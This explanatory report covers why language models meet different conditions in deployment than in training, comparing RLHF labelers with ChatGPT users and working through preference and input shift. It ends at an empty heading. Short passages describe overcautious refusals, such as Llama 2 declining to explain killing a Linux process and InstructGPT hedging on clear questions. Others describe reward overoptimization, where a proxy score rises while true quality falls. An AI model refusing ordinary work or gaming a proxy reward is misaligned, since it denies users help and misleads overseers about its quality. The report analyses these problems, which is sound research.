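# Why language models meet different conditions in use than in training: users, labelers and rare inputs

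## Training conditions, deployment conditions and the ways they can differ

A large language model is a program that has learned to predict text. To turn one into an assistant, a developer trains it further on sample requests and on judgments of its answers, then releases it to users, most of whom neither wrote those requests nor judged the answers. A prompt is the text the model receives, and its context is whatever surrounds the request, such as earlier messages or attached files. The *training distribution* describes how likely different prompts, contexts and judgments are to occur in the training data. The *deployment distribution* describes how likely different users, inputs and contexts are to occur once the model is in use. Any difference between the two distributions is a *distribution shift*.

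Some shift is almost unavoidable because the training data must exist before the finished model has any users. A shift doesn't necessarily make the model fail. For example, a model that handled every kind of request equally well would perform just as well if the mix of requests changed. How much a shift hurts performance depends on what has changed, and knowing where the training data come from helps identify that.

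### How a developer makes an assistant

Training begins with *pretraining*, in which a network learns to predict the next token (a word or piece of a word) in a very large body of text. The result, a base model, is not yet an assistant. *What Broke & Why* (2026), a practical guide to the later stages of training, gives the example of a base model that continues a quiz question with another quiz question, because quiz questions usually follow one another in its training text.

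InstructGPT, which OpenAI made from its GPT-3 base model, is the standard historical example of the later stages. *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (Ouyang, Wu and colleagues, 2022) describes three steps, each with its own set of prompts.

In *supervised fine-tuning*, labelers (people a developer pays to write or compare responses) wrote a good response to each of about 13,000 prompts. OpenAI then trained the model to imitate those responses.

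The *reward model* used about 33,000 prompts. For each one a labeler ranked between four and nine responses, which yields between 6 and 36 pairwise comparisons. Records of this sort are *preference data*. OpenAI then trained a second model to take in a prompt and a response and output a single number, so that the response the labeler preferred tends to get the higher one. The assumption that links scores to choices is the Bradley-Terry model of 1952, which Liu, Shi and Sun (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, set out in statistical terms:

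P(A preferred to B) = 1 / (1 + e^−(score of A − score of B))

Equal scores give a probability of 50%, a lead of one point gives 73%, and a lead of two points gives 88%. The probability depends only on the difference between the scores, so adding ten to every score would not change any prediction.

*Reinforcement learning* used about 31,000 prompts and no human answers or ratings. The model wrote a response, the reward model scored it, and an algorithm adjusted the model to make high-scoring responses more probable. OpenAI also subtracted a penalty from the score that grew as the model's response probabilities moved away from those of the fine-tuned model it started from. This distance is usually measured by the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence. The whole procedure is called *reinforcement learning from human feedback* (RLHF).

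The human part of the process thus ended before the last step began. About 40 contractors had given their preferences on prompts that came largely from customers trying out OpenAI's models, and those preferences determined the score of every response the model produced afterwards.

Training practice has changed considerably. The textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) notes that production systems rarely make a single pass through these steps; developers keep updating the preference data, reward models and test prompts. It also lists judgments by AI graders (models that compare responses in place of labelers) as a common format for preference data. These judgments are cheap to scale but prone to inheriting the grading model's biases. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) describes a shift towards synthetic data, which algorithms generate to resemble real data. For mathematics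 or code, developers can often do without preference judgments because a program can check whether the answer matches or the tests pass.

Lambert's book *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* illustrates the change in scale with Tülu 3, a 2024 model with a fully public recipe. Its developers fine-tuned it on about a million mostly synthetic examples, then trained it on about a million preference pairs, then used reinforcement learning on roughly 10,000 prompts with checkable answers. Lambert adds that the developers of the most complex models no longer release the full details, so the published recipes cover only part of the field.

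Some recent reports do go into detail, including one by the Chinese developer DeepSeek (2026) on its V4.1-Flash model. The company left its training algorithms unchanged and put nearly all its effort into producing tasks. Each task combines a problem, an environment to work in and a way to verify the result. Models build most of these tasks. Some start from public code repositories, and others from work sessions and failures that DeepSeek's employees and outside partners send back, which the company reconstructs so that the model can practice on them.

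These practices bring training partly closer to use. Replaying real failures clearly does, at least for the ways employees and partners use the model. But the tasks that are easiest to add by the million are those a program can check, and no program can check whether advice about a divorce was good. According to Lambert, about three quarters of the roughly 800,000 examples in one fine-tuning stage of DeepSeek's R1 model were reasoning problems, and the rest were general queries. That ratio presumably reflects what the company wanted to improve more than what people ask for.

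### Input shift, preference shift and coverage gaps

One can write the deployment distribution as a product:

P(user) × P(input | user) × P(better response | input, user)

P(user) is the probability that the next request comes from a given person. P(input | user) is the probability that this person makes a given request in a given context. P(better response | input, user) is the probability that one response serves that person better than another. Training data have a similar structure, except that one person often writes the prompt and someone else judges the response. In use, the person who asks is normally the person the answer has to serve.

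*TPO* (Jian and Yang, 2026) breaks preference data down in nearly the same way, into the proportions of different groups of people, the prompts within each group, and the preferences for a given prompt and pair of responses. It allows each to shift separately and proposes a training method that guards against limited shifts in each.

An *input shift* is a difference in how often familiar kinds of input occur, while the better answer to each input stays the same. Statisticians call this covariate shift. *Measuring Distribution Shift in User Prompts and Its Effects on LLM Performance* (Seegmiller and Preum, 2026) applies the term to the difference between the prompts in a model's fine-tuning data and the prompts users send after release.

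A *preference shift* is a difference in which response is better for the same input, because the people judging or the circumstances differ. Liu and colleagues give an example, though they use it for another purpose. A user asked two models who the president of South Africa was, and preferred the answer "Cyril Ramaphosa" to "Jacob Zuma". In 2017, when Zuma was president, the same user should have preferred "Jacob Zuma".

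A *coverage gap* is an input that has some probability of occurring in deployment but none of occurring in training. What counts as a gap depends on how finely inputs are distinguished. Almost every long prompt is unique as a string of characters, so nearly all of deployment is a coverage gap at that level of detail, but there is hardly any gap if all "requests in English" are grouped together. The term is therefore useful only after someone has sorted inputs into kinds, preferably kinds within which the model behaves similarly, and people can reasonably disagree about how to sort them. A model may also know about a subject that is missing from its post-training prompts, since the pretraining text may cover it extensively.

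A change in who uses a model can cause an input shift and a preference shift at once. Suppose beginners and experienced programmers paste in the same error message, and beginners want a long explanation while experienced programmers want a short one. If beginners go from a fifth of the people asking to four fifths, the majority preference changes from a short explanation to a long one, even though no individual's preference has changed. Beginners will also ask different questions, which shifts the inputs.

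### A worked example

Take a model whose training and use consist of two kinds of request. The figures are invented.

| Kind of request | Share of training | Share of use | Failure rate | Importance weight |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Coding | 90% | 40% | 1% | 0.44 |
| Personal advice | 10% | 60% | 5% | 6 |

On the training mix, the average failure rate is 0.9 × 1% + 0.1 × 5% = 1.4%. In use, it is 0.4 × 1% + 0.6 × 5% = 3.4%, more than double, although the model is the same.

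A developer whose test prompts all come from the training mix can estimate the failure rate in deployment by *importance weighting*, which multiplies each test result by the probability of that kind of prompt in deployment divided by its probability in training. The weight is 0.4 / 0.9, or about 0.44, for coding and 0.6 / 0.1, or 6, for advice. Out of 1,000 test prompts, 900 concern coding and the model fails on 9 of them, while 100 concern advice and it fails on 5. Without weights, that makes 14 failures in 1,000. With weights, it makes 9 × 0.44 + 5 × 6 ≈ 34 in 1,000, which is the 3.4% failure rate that users meet. Weighting the test results improves only the estimate. To make the model better at advice, the developer would have to train it differently, for instance by applying the weights to the training examples.

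The correction also makes the weighted estimate less precise. The advice estimate is based on 100 prompts, and every failure among them counts six times. With eight failures instead of five, which could easily happen by chance, the weighted estimate would be 5.2%. The weighted estimate has a standard error of about 1.3 percentage points, compared with about 0.6 for an estimate from 1,000 prompts drawn from real use.

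Suppose 5% of use is a third kind of request that training never contained, such as managing a user's email account, and coding and advice share the rest in the same proportion as before. The weight for email would be 0.05 divided by zero, which is undefined, and there are no test results to multiply by it. The developer can conclude only that the overall failure rate is between 3.2% (if the model never fails at email) and 8.2% (if it always does). To narrow that range, the developer needs either some test prompts about email or an argument that skill at the other tasks carries over.

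Importance weights on prompts don't correct for a preference shift either. If users would reject a fifth of the advice that labelers passed, the failure rate on advice is 24%, and the overall rate in use is 14.8% with only the two original kinds of request. The weighted estimate would still be 3.4%, because it uses test results based on the labelers' verdicts.

### The shift that training itself causes

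Jian and Yang's breakdown has one further factor, the pair of responses that the judge compares, which they hold fixed. This makes sense for a dataset collected once, but during reinforcement learning the responses change. Most of InstructGPT's comparisons involved responses from models that had been through supervised fine-tuning only. As reinforcement learning makes high-scoring responses more probable, the model's output becomes less like the text the reward model was trained on, and the scores become less trustworthy while training relies on them more.

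Gao, Schulman and Hilton measured this in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (2022) without paying people for thousands of judgments. They used one large, fixed reward model in place of human judges, trained smaller reward models to imitate it, and then optimized against the smaller models. According to the summary in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization* (2026), the true score, which the large model gives, first rises roughly with the square root of the KL distance from the starting model and then falls. *Overoptimization* is the stretch where the smaller model's score keeps rising while the true score falls.

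*Off-Policy Corrected Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Ackermann, Ishida and Sugiyama, 2025) argues that more preference data need not solve this problem. With unlimited comparisons of the original model's responses, training finds the reward model that best approximates human judgment on those responses. If the reward model is too simple to match human judgment everywhere, a different one is generally best for the model's later responses, and training on the original comparisons without adjusting the data never finds it. A reward model flexible enough to match human judgment exactly would, with enough data, be right about both the original and the later responses.

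Their remedy is again importance weighting. Each weight is the probability of the two responses under the current model divided by their probability under the original one. This weight always exists because a language model gives every possible response a probability above zero. On a summarization task with a one-billion-parameter model, the method raised the share of summaries that beat a reference summary from 62.9% to 73.6%, as judged by another AI model. It is less clear how much of the gain comes from the weights, because the researchers raised each one to the power 0.001 to keep the variance down, which turns even a ratio of a million into about 1.01. They also measured the KL penalty from the latest model at each stage instead of the original one, which may have helped by itself.

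The shift is not always harmful. *Calibrated Decision Rewards* (2026) describes an experiment that trained a small model, Qwen3-1.7B, on a reward taken from a judge model's estimate of how likely an answer is to be correct. The experiment compared all 25,600 answers per run with an answer key that the judge never saw. The model's answers changed during training, but the average reward never rose above the true accuracy, and the gap between the two stayed flat. Lambert, by contrast, considers overoptimization unavoidable in RLHF because a learned reward is always an approximation. The two positions can be reconciled because the experiment used questions with right answers, while RLHF is also used for tasks that have no answer key, such as choosing the better of two condolence letters.

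This problem is related to the subject of this report but separate from it. If labelers and users were the same people, sending the same prompts in the same proportions, there would be no input shift, preference shift or coverage gap, but the reward model could still go wrong as the language model's responses changed. The literature uses "distribution shift" for both kinds of problem, which can cause confusion. *Generalisation of RLHF under Reward Shift and Clipped KL Regularisation* (2026), for example, uses it to mean the mismatch between the reward model's training data and the responses that the trained language model later produces. The paper's mathematical bound on the total error has separate terms for this mismatch and for ordinary sampling error.

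### Errors on familiar inputs

A model can also be wrong about things it saw often in training. In the worked example, the model fails on 1% of coding requests even though coding made up nine tenths of the training data. Testing on fresh prompts from the training distribution finds such errors, because neither an input shift nor a coverage gap can cause failures there. In use, the model fails on 3.4% of requests. Without any shift it would fail on 1.4%, and the shift accounts for the other 2 percentage points.

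Real failures are harder to sort. Ouyang and colleagues listed three mistakes that InstructGPT still made. It sometimes accepted the false premise of a question, and they suspected that too few training prompts contained false premises, which would make this a matter of coverage. It also hedged when a question had a fairly clear answer, which they suspected was because they had told labelers to reward humility about what one knows. If users would have preferred a direct answer, this is a preference shift. Finally, it did worse when a request set several conditions at once, such as ten films from the 1930s that are set in France. They offered no cause for this, but they reported that 26.3% of the reward model's training prompts contained explicit constraints (not counting safety constraints). Plain error is therefore a better explanation than unfamiliarity, although the figure does not separate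 prompts with one constraint from prompts with several. These explanations were not tested, which would have required, for example, adding a few thousand false-premise prompts and training again.

Lambert and Calandra (2023), in *The Alignment Ceiling*, called this whole family of problems *objective mismatch*. The term came from an older branch of reinforcement learning, in which an agent first learns to predict its surroundings and then acts on those predictions, but better predictions do not always lead to better actions. They criticized RLHF developers for training the reward model, training the assistant and evaluating the result separately, while assuming that a rising reward meant an improving assistant. The preference data came from a closed distribution that did not match the end users, and reward models often agreed with only 60 to 75% of the human choices held back for testing.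 One symptom they listed was the refusal of Meta's Llama 2 to explain how to "kill" a Linux process, which means stopping a program.

The name describes a real pattern but is too broad to serve as a diagnosis. A mismatch between labelers and users requires different prompts or judges, overoptimization requires comparisons of the model's newer responses, and a reward model that is wrong on familiar text must itself be improved. In a later book, Lambert explains the Linux refusals more carefully, attributing them to the training methods together with the developers' guidelines for the data, and partly to deployment settings such as the system prompt (the standing instructions before a conversation). He considers it an open question which training errors lead to which failures.

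## Who the labelers are and who the users are

The labelers who judge a model's answers respond to a job advertisement, pass a test and follow written rules, while users just open an app. Counts of who belongs to each group can partly show how much the groups differ, but the public counts are much better for users than for labelers.

### The contractors behind InstructGPT

OpenAI found InstructGPT's roughly 40 labelers through Upwork, a marketplace for freelancers, and Scale AI, a supplier of training data. Applicants took a test in which they marked texts that contained sensitive material, such as toxic, sexual or political content, and ranked several answers to the same prompt. OpenAI checked how often they agreed with its own researchers on both tasks. Applicants also wrote answers to delicate prompts, and OpenAI graded these answers from 1 to 7. Because OpenAI could not legally hire by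 demographic group, it asked applicants for which topics and cultural groups they felt able to recognize sensitive speech. The rough pass marks were 75% agreement and a grade of 6, but the final selection was subjective.

Nineteen labelers answered a voluntary survey. Of these, 22% were Filipino, 22% Bangladeshi and 17% American. Half were men and 44% were women. About three quarters were under 35, none was over 64, and nine in ten had a university degree. With so few respondents, one person changes a figure by about five percentage points, and the half who did not reply may differ from those who did.

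According to *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback*, OpenAI aligned the model to the preferences of "a specific group of people (mostly our labelers and researchers)". The researchers are included because they wrote the labelers' instructions and settled their doubtful cases in a shared chat room.

### Labelers in 2025 and 2026

Some of this work has since moved from generalists to specialists. Advisor Perspectives' *Some AI Gig Workers Make $1,000 an Hour. Can That Last?* (2026) reports that Mercor, a company founded in 2023, pays around 30,000 people by the hour to train models in their own fields, often for OpenAI, Anthropic and Google. They include lawyers, doctors, cooks and osteopaths. PYMNTS's *AI Labs Pay Lawyers $400 an Hour to Train Models* (2026) reported that recruiters were offering attorneys $400 an hour in October. Pin, a recruiting vendor, puts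 the going rate for experienced evaluators without such a specialty at $40 to $65 an hour. Pin also reports that Surge AI, a competitor of Mercor, has contracted more than 20,000 people with doctorates; none of the 19 InstructGPT respondents had a doctorate.

Many of these specialists take the work because other work is scarce. Bianet's *Humans in the machine* (2026) lists professionals facing layoffs, underemployed writers, employees with a side job and recent graduates with advanced degrees.

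凤凰网's *他们的新工作，是教AI取代自己* (2026), a Chinese-language feature whose title means "Their new job is teaching AI to replace them", describes the work of a former journalist under the pseudonym Katya. On her first project for Mercor, several hundred people invented questions that users might ask. They wrote an ideal answer to each, then listed in detail the criteria that make an answer ideal. Nobody told her whose model the work was for, and managers spoke only of "the client". On her second project, she graded a chatbot's conversations with real users on whether it had followed instructions and whether its tone was right. Many of the users seemed to be Malaysians and Vietnamese practicing their English.

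Most tasks lack automatic tests. An AI grader can instead check any number of new answers against lists of criteria like those from Katya's first project. AI graders are therefore part of the labeler population, though demographics such as age and nationality don't apply to them. Human preferences still influence the verdicts indirectly, through the criteria and the grader's own training. Many of the individual quirks of 40 people cancel out in an average, but a single AI grader's quirks persist even across a million verdicts.

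Hiring more people doesn't by itself make labelers more like users. A random sample of 40 users would estimate an evenly split preference with a standard error of about 8 percentage points, and a sample of 30,000 would reduce that to 0.3. But Mercor doesn't pick its specialists at random from the users. If specialists prefer a terse answer 20 points more often than users do, the estimate will be about 20 points off however many specialists vote.

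Developers mostly keep the mix of labelers behind any particular model secret. No leading developer appears to have published a table like InstructGPT's for its 2025 or 2026 models, or to have said what share of the judgments came from specialists, cheaper online workers and AI graders. The figures above come from journalists and companies that sell labelers' time. They show who is available for hire, but not who shaped a given model.

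### The people who use ChatGPT

Chatterji, Cunningham and colleagues (2025), several of whom worked at OpenAI, used the company's own records for *How People Use ChatGPT*. They counted the messages on individual plans from the launch in November 2022 onwards. They also sampled about 1.1 million conversations from May 2024 to mid-2025 and had AI models classify one message from each, so that no researcher read any. They estimated gender by matching users' first names against public lists of names, and took age from what users had entered when registering.

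By the end of July 2025, ChatGPT had more than 700 million weekly users, equal to nearly 10% of the world's adults, although some people have more than one account. In the first few months after launch, about 80% of users with classifiable names had typically masculine names. By June 2025, that share had fallen to 48%. Among adults who gave their age, those between 18 and 25 sent about 46% of the messages.

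The study excludes business and school accounts. Its classified sample also leaves out deleted conversations, banned accounts, people who gave their age as under 18, people who used ChatGPT without logging in, and people who had refused to let OpenAI train on their messages. The sample therefore represents users whose conversations could become training data better than it represents users in general.

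ChatGPT's users have kept changing since then. More than a billion people now use it, according to OpenAI's *From asking to doing* (2026), and people over 35 send a growing share of the messages in almost every country. OpenAI's *How ChatGPT adoption has expanded* (2026) reports that more than half of active users write mainly in a language other than English, most often Spanish, Portuguese or Arabic. Relative growth since 2023 has been fastest in Africa and Asia. The newest release, OpenAI's *Signals individual data* (2026), runs to September 2026 but still leaves out company accounts and Codex, OpenAI's programming agent. OpenAI warns that the data probably understates business and technical use.

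The next table compares these users with InstructGPT's labelers. The users' age and gender figures are OpenAI's for March 2026, as reported by Thrive Agency (2026), a marketing firm.

| | InstructGPT's labelers | ChatGPT's users in 2026 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Under 35 | 74% of respondents | 66% of messages |
| 65 or older | None of 19 respondents | 2.4% of messages |
| Women | 44% of respondents | 53.5% of messages, judging by first names |
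| English | About 96% of the training data | Main language of fewer than half of users |

The comparison is loose because it compares people with messages, and labelers from several years ago with members of the public who received answers those labelers never judged. But it suggests that the labelers' youth is a poor reason for calling them unrepresentative of users. Even the absence of anyone over 64 is weak evidence, because if 2.4% of a large population were that old, a random group of 19 would include none of them 63% of the time. Language is a much better reason for calling the labelers unrepresentative.

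Young people's share of use is also falling. In the data that Thrive Agency copied, 18-to-24-year-olds sent 36.1% of messages in April 2025 and 30.3% in March 2026. Measuring the decline from the 46% in the earlier study would overstate it, because that figure covers a wider age band and an earlier period.

### What pulls the two groups apart

Recruitment first limits labelers to people who want paid work on a computer, find the advertisement and can accept its terms. Katya's terms included a background check and monitoring software. Users don't have to meet these conditions, and many of them would never apply for the work.

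Screening then narrows the pool. Suppose half the applicants agree with the researchers on 85% of comparisons and the other half on 65%, and that everyone must reach 75% on a test of 40 comparisons. About 97% of the first group and 12% of the second pass, so the first group makes up 89% of those hired. These numbers are invented, and OpenAI's real pass marks were flexible, but any test of agreement with the researchers tends to raise the share of people who agree with them.

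The effect of screening may have been weak in practice. OpenAI also hired a separate group from the same suppliers without the screening test. Its members agreed with one another 77.3% of the time, compared with 72.6% for the screened labelers. The difference may have other causes, such as the particular answers each group saw, so it doesn't prove that screening made labelers more varied. But it does count against the idea that screening produced 40 labelers who all judged answers as the researchers did.

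Pay affects both who does the work and how they do it. A rate that attracts a graduate in Dhaka may not attract one in Zurich. The highest rates go to the professions whose work developers most want their models to do, and nobody seems to offer those rates to people who find websites confusing. Labelers also work under time pressure and have their work reviewed. *Ghost Workers in the AI Machine*, a Communications Workers of America report on data workers in the United States, lists time pressure, unclear evaluation metrics and inadequate training among their problems. On Katya's first project, other workers reviewed what she had written. Unlike a user, a labeler in that position has a reason to predict what the reviewer will accept.

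Language differences between labelers and users are easy to overlook because a request that no labeler can read produces no judgment. OpenAI generally told InstructGPT's labelers to skip anything they lacked the expertise to evaluate, although some used a translation service for simple instructions. OpenAI thought the true share of English in the data might be 99% or more. Developers don't publish how many of their current labelers read Portuguese or Arabic.

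Written guidelines matter because labelers are supposed to apply them rather than their own taste. OpenAI told labelers to put helpfulness to the user first while collecting InstructGPT's training data, but to put truthfulness and harmlessness first on most tasks in the final evaluation. The same labeler could therefore judge the same two answers differently in the two phases without having changed her mind. The more closely labelers follow such rules, the less their labels depend on their own backgrounds and the more they depend on who wrote the rules. Guidelines can also bring labelers closer to users. For example, the evaluation instructions warned labelers not to assume that "football" means American football, a correction that many users outside the United States would want.

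The last difference is familiarity with chatbots. Zhou, Gligorić and colleagues (2025), in *Attention to Non-Adopters*, recruited 500 people in the United States through Prolific, a platform where researchers hire online participants and labelers. Fewer than 5% had never used a chat model. The paper contrasts this with a survey in which 66% of Americans had never used ChatGPT. The two figures are not strictly comparable, because someone who has used only Google's Gemini has used a chat model but not ChatGPT.

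The share of American adults who say they use ChatGPT has also risen, from 34% to 44% in the year to February 2026, according to Pew Research Center's *Americans and AI 2026* (2026), although a change in the wording of the question may explain part of the rise. The figure was 61% among adults under 30 and 19% among those 65 and over. *Americans are increasingly using AI bots* (Guskin and Schreier, 2026) gives Pew's result for chatbots of any kind as 49%. About half of American adults have therefore never used a chatbot, which is still at least ten times the share that Zhou and colleagues found among their recruits.

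But this compares labelers with the whole population, and everyone who uses a chatbot has used one. On this measure, experienced labelers are closer to today's users than to the public. The finding does show that labelers differ from people who might start using chatbots next year and from beginners, who may not know that they can ask for a shorter answer.

Zhou and colleagues interviewed 23 non-adopters and surveyed 230 people, 136 of them non-adopters, to learn who those people might be. They defined non-adopters as people who used chat models once every couple of months or less. In the survey, non-adopters tended to have less education than regular users, to live in rural or suburban areas and to be women. Non-adopters were also more than four times as likely as regular users to put physical tasks among the three most important to them, and 60% more likely to choose caring for others.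 Many of the interviewees wanted to use a chatbot but found new technology hard to learn. Long answers were also an obstacle for people who speak English as a second language.

The researchers found all of these people online and interviewed them in English, so the people least exposed to chatbots are probably missing. The gender gap also may not hold elsewhere, since people with typically feminine names now account for most ChatGPT use worldwide. The study is suggestive evidence at best about what future users will want, but it does give a reason to doubt that a pool of habitual users can represent them.

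### Judging an answer to someone else's question

Even labelers who matched the users in age, country, language, education and experience would still be judging answers to questions that someone else had asked. OpenAI told InstructGPT's labelers to infer what the user wanted as best they could and to skip a prompt if the task was very unclear. The labelers could not see where the answer would appear or what the user would do with it. OpenAI acknowledged that a labeler's reading of a prompt might differ from what the user had meant.

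The difference between labelers and users matters when the best answer depends on facts that the user left out. It hardly matters for many other requests, such as "Who built the Statue of Liberty?", because anyone can judge the answer without knowing who asked.

A user might write, "I have $5,000 to spare. Should I pay down my student loan or keep the money?" Suppose that 70% of the people who send this message have other savings and 30% have none. Those with savings should usually pay down the loan, while those without should usually keep the cash for emergencies. The model could also ask about savings first, which works for both groups but annoys a few people. The table shows made-up probabilities that each response serves the person who receives it.

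| Response | Has other savings (70%) | Has none (30%) | All users |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Pay down the loan | 90% | 20% | 69% |
| Keep the money | 30% | 90% | 48% |
| Ask about savings, then advise | 85% | 85% | 85% |

A labeler's preference now depends on how she deals with not knowing whether the user has savings. If labelers picture the typical user, who has savings, they choose "pay down the loan". They then agree almost unanimously in the preference data on a response that fails most of the people without savings. Matching the labelers to the users doesn't fix this, because each labeler still guesses at the same typical user.

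If labelers instead put themselves in the user's place, matching them to the users has some effect. The evaluation guidelines for InstructGPT encouraged this in borderline cases by asking labelers which answer they would rather receive. In a matched pool, 70% of labelers have savings and prefer "pay down the loan" to the question about savings, while 30% prefer the question. Users would vote the same way. The data now include the minority's preference, but the reward model still learns to score "pay down the loan" highest. Each comparison records which response a person prefers but not by how much, so the data don't show that one group gains 5 points from "pay down the loan" while the other loses 65.

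A third labeler might consider everyone who could have sent the message. She would choose the question about savings, since it serves 85% of them and the next best response serves 69%. Here, judging for someone else gives a better result than letting each user vote for what suits them, because the labeler doesn't know which user she is judging for. Labelers do have to guess, but the harm comes from guessing one situation and forgetting the others, which guidelines can discourage. InstructGPT's guidelines did so to some extent by counting a request for clarification as helpful when an instruction was too confusing, but the message about the loan is clear and lacks a fact.

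How often this happens is hard to measure. Labelers marked 7.9% of the prompts for InstructGPT's reward model as ambiguous, and 0.9% of those for supervised fine-tuning as dependent on the user's identity. Both figures probably underestimate the frequency, because labelers had already skipped the least clear prompts and because a prompt with a missing fact can look complete to anyone who doesn't know the fact. The proportion must also vary by request type, and will be higher for personal advice than for trivia.

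Finally, the labeler does not see how the advice turns out. A user who pays down the loan and loses her job two months later finds out that she should have kept the money. The labeler who approved the advice never finds out, and the preference data is not corrected. Even if the user had rated the answer herself on the day she received it, she would have known about her savings but not that she would lose her job.

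## When different judges would teach a model different things

The differences between labelers and users matter only if they change what a model learns. The argument that they do has four steps:

1. Labelers and users are different people in different situations.
2. They therefore prefer different responses to some of the same requests.
3. The preference data, and any reward model trained on it, reflect the labelers' preferences.
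4. The finished model therefore serves some users worse than it could have.

Labelers and users differ in language, pay and familiarity with chatbots, but they may still prefer the same answers. Even when they disagree, the disagreement may never appear in the comparisons. When it does appear, the loss can in principle be large, as simple arithmetic shows.

### How a majority becomes near certainty

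Suppose a request has two plausible responses, a short one (A) and one that explains its reasoning (B). Seventy percent of labelers prefer A, while 70% of users prefer B. Reward model training applies the Bradley-Terry model backwards, from the choices to the difference between the scores:

score of A − score of B = ln(share preferring A / share preferring B) = ln(0.7 / 0.3) ≈ 0.85

Reinforcement learning then looks for the model with the highest value of

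average score − λ × KL divergence from the starting model

The penalty coefficient λ sets the price of moving away from the starting model. *Mitigating Mismatch within Reference-based Preference Optimization* (2026) describes this as the canonical objective. Its exact solution is exponential in the scores:

odds of A over B after training = odds before training × e^(score difference / λ)

If the starting model wrote A and B equally often and λ is 0.1, the odds of A over B after training are e^8.47, or about 4,800 to 1, so the model writes A 99.98% of the time. Only 30% of users get the response they prefer, whereas training on users' own preferences would have satisfied 70%.

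| Labelers who prefer A | Score difference | Odds of A over B after training | How often the model writes A |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 51% | 0.04 | 1.5 to 1 | 60% |
| 55% | 0.20 | 7 to 1 | 88% |
| 60% | 0.41 | 58 to 1 | 98% |
| 70% | 0.85 | 4,800 to 1 | 99.98% |

With λ at 1, the model would write A exactly as often as labelers chose it. A smaller λ exaggerates the majority's share. *Optimal Use of Preferences in Artificial Intelligence Algorithms* (2026) proves more generally that as the penalty shrinks, the model concentrates on the response that is best by the standard used in training, and does worse than it could for anyone whose standard puts another response first. If users are evenly split, a random sample of 40 labelers will typically be off by 8 points, which is enough to make the model write one of the responses 96% of the time.

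What a model learns to write depends mainly on which answer most labelers prefer, and hardly at all on the size of that majority once it exceeds 60%. If 90% of labelers and 60% of users preferred A, a model trained on either group would write A almost every time. The 40% of users who prefer B would be badly served either way. Better-matched labelers would not prevent this, because the loss comes from giving everyone the same model.

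Real training stops before reaching the exact solution, and the starting odds are rarely equal. If the starting model wrote B a thousand times as often as A, the odds would end at only 4.8 to 1. In many preference datasets, only one labeler judges a given prompt, so the reward model has to estimate the 70–30 split from choices on similar prompts.

### Do different people prefer different responses?

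The best-known attempt to find out is PRISM, a dataset that Kirk, Whitefield and colleagues (2024) describe in *The PRISM Alignment Dataset*. In late 2023 they used Prolific to recruit 1,500 English-speaking people born in 75 countries, who held 8,011 conversations with 21 language models. Participants chose their own topics, but for some conversations they were asked to pick one that touched on their values or that people in their community would disagree about. Up to four models answered each opening message, and the participant rated every answer on a slider from "Terrible" to "Perfect". Unlike most labelers, participants received no guidelines about what makes an answer good.

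Kirk and colleagues then ranked the models separately for different groups. Compared with the overall ranking, Google's PaLM 2 fell four places among participants in the United States, Llama 7B fell seven in Asia, and Mistral 7B rose seven in Africa. Rankings also varied by topic. Zephyr 7B did well on controversial subjects and poorly in open conversations, while Claude 2 did the reverse. However, random samples of 100 participants also produced very different rankings of the top ten, so some of the regional differences are probably due to chance.

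Different groups also raise different subjects, which could explain part of the disagreement between them. Kirk and colleagues checked this by finding prompts with the same meaning from different people. In one cluster, seven religious and seven irreligious participants asked whether God exists. Individuals' preferences still differed when the prompt was the same.

Petrova, Gordon and Blindow (2026) found a similar pattern in a larger study of newer models, *Unpacking Human Preference for LLMs*. They collected comparisons of 28 models from 23,404 people in the United States and Britain. On average, a model's rank within an age group differed from its overall rank by 2.8 places, compared with 1.5 for political groups and 1.3 for ethnic groups. Magistral Medium, a Mistral model, ranked first among Americans aged 18 to 34 and fifth among those 55 and over. In Britain it ranked second in the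 younger group and tenth in the older one.

Rank changes exaggerate the disagreement, since many of the lower-ranked models had nearly equal scores, and a small difference in taste can move a model several places. The people in this study also agreed on the top model. Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro came first overall, with a 95.6% probability of really being the best, and first on each of the five qualities that participants judged. The researchers all work for Prolific, which benefits if developers conclude that they need more representative participants, so the emphasis on disagreement deserves scrutiny, though the data are public.

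Nearly everyone prefers a correct answer to a wrong one, and much of what people ask has a correct answer. On average, PRISM participants rated the importance of factuality, fluency and helpfulness between 86 and 89 out of 100. They gave an average of 54 to the importance of a model sharing their values, and those ratings varied widely. PRISM overstates how often people disagree in ordinary use, because its instructions steered most conversations towards values and controversy.

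Demographic groups explain less of people's disagreement than one might expect. *HumT DumT* (2025), a study of how human-like chatbots' language is, used the PRISM ratings to test whether the preferred tone varied with race, gender, age or familiarity with language models. It found no statistically significant differences. Ali, Zhao and colleagues (2025), in *Operationalizing Pluralistic Values in Large Language Model Alignment*, had 1,095 people in the United States and Germany rate responses to prompts about gender. Groups differed on average (men, for instance, rated responses as less toxic than women did), but people within a group also disagreed with one another. Within each group, Krippendorff's alpha for toxicity ratings was between 0.33 and 0.44, where 1 means perfect agreement and 0 means no more agreement than chance would produce.

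Labelers and users prefer different responses to some requests, mainly ones about values, style and personal circumstances. Differences in expertise or savings may matter more than differences in age, gender or ethnicity, but none of these studies grouped people by expertise or savings.

### What the preference data pass on

Kirk and colleagues compared finished models, so their rankings don't show what would happen if each group trained its own. Ali and colleagues trained seven open models, with between 1 and 14 billion parameters, on the ratings of different groups. They used direct preference optimization (DPO), which trains the language model on preferred and rejected responses without a separate reward model. An AI grader, GPT-4o-mini, scored the outputs. Models trained on women's ratings scored 3.5 percentage points lower on toxicity than models trained on men's. Emotional awareness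 was 4.9 points higher with liberals' ratings than with conservatives', and 4.6 points higher with White participants' ratings than with Black participants'.

The judges' identity therefore had a small effect on the result. Training on everyone's toxicity ratings lowered toxicity by 24 points compared with no training, about seven times the difference between men's and women's ratings. The arithmetic above would predict a small effect if the groups usually leaned the same way and differed only in how strongly. The researchers also sought contentious material, choosing prompts about gender and generating the responses with a model that had no safety filtering. The effect might be even smaller with ordinary requests, at least for these two qualities.

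How the developer handled disagreement between raters mattered more than the choice of group. Keeping each person's rating of a response reduced toxicity by 24 points, while replacing the ratings with the majority's verdict reduced it by 16. Averaging the ratings, which partly reflects the views of people who were outvoted, reduced it by 23. Averaging also leaves only one rating per response, so the smaller number of training examples cannot fully explain why the majority's verdict did worse.

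#### The test with held-out labelers

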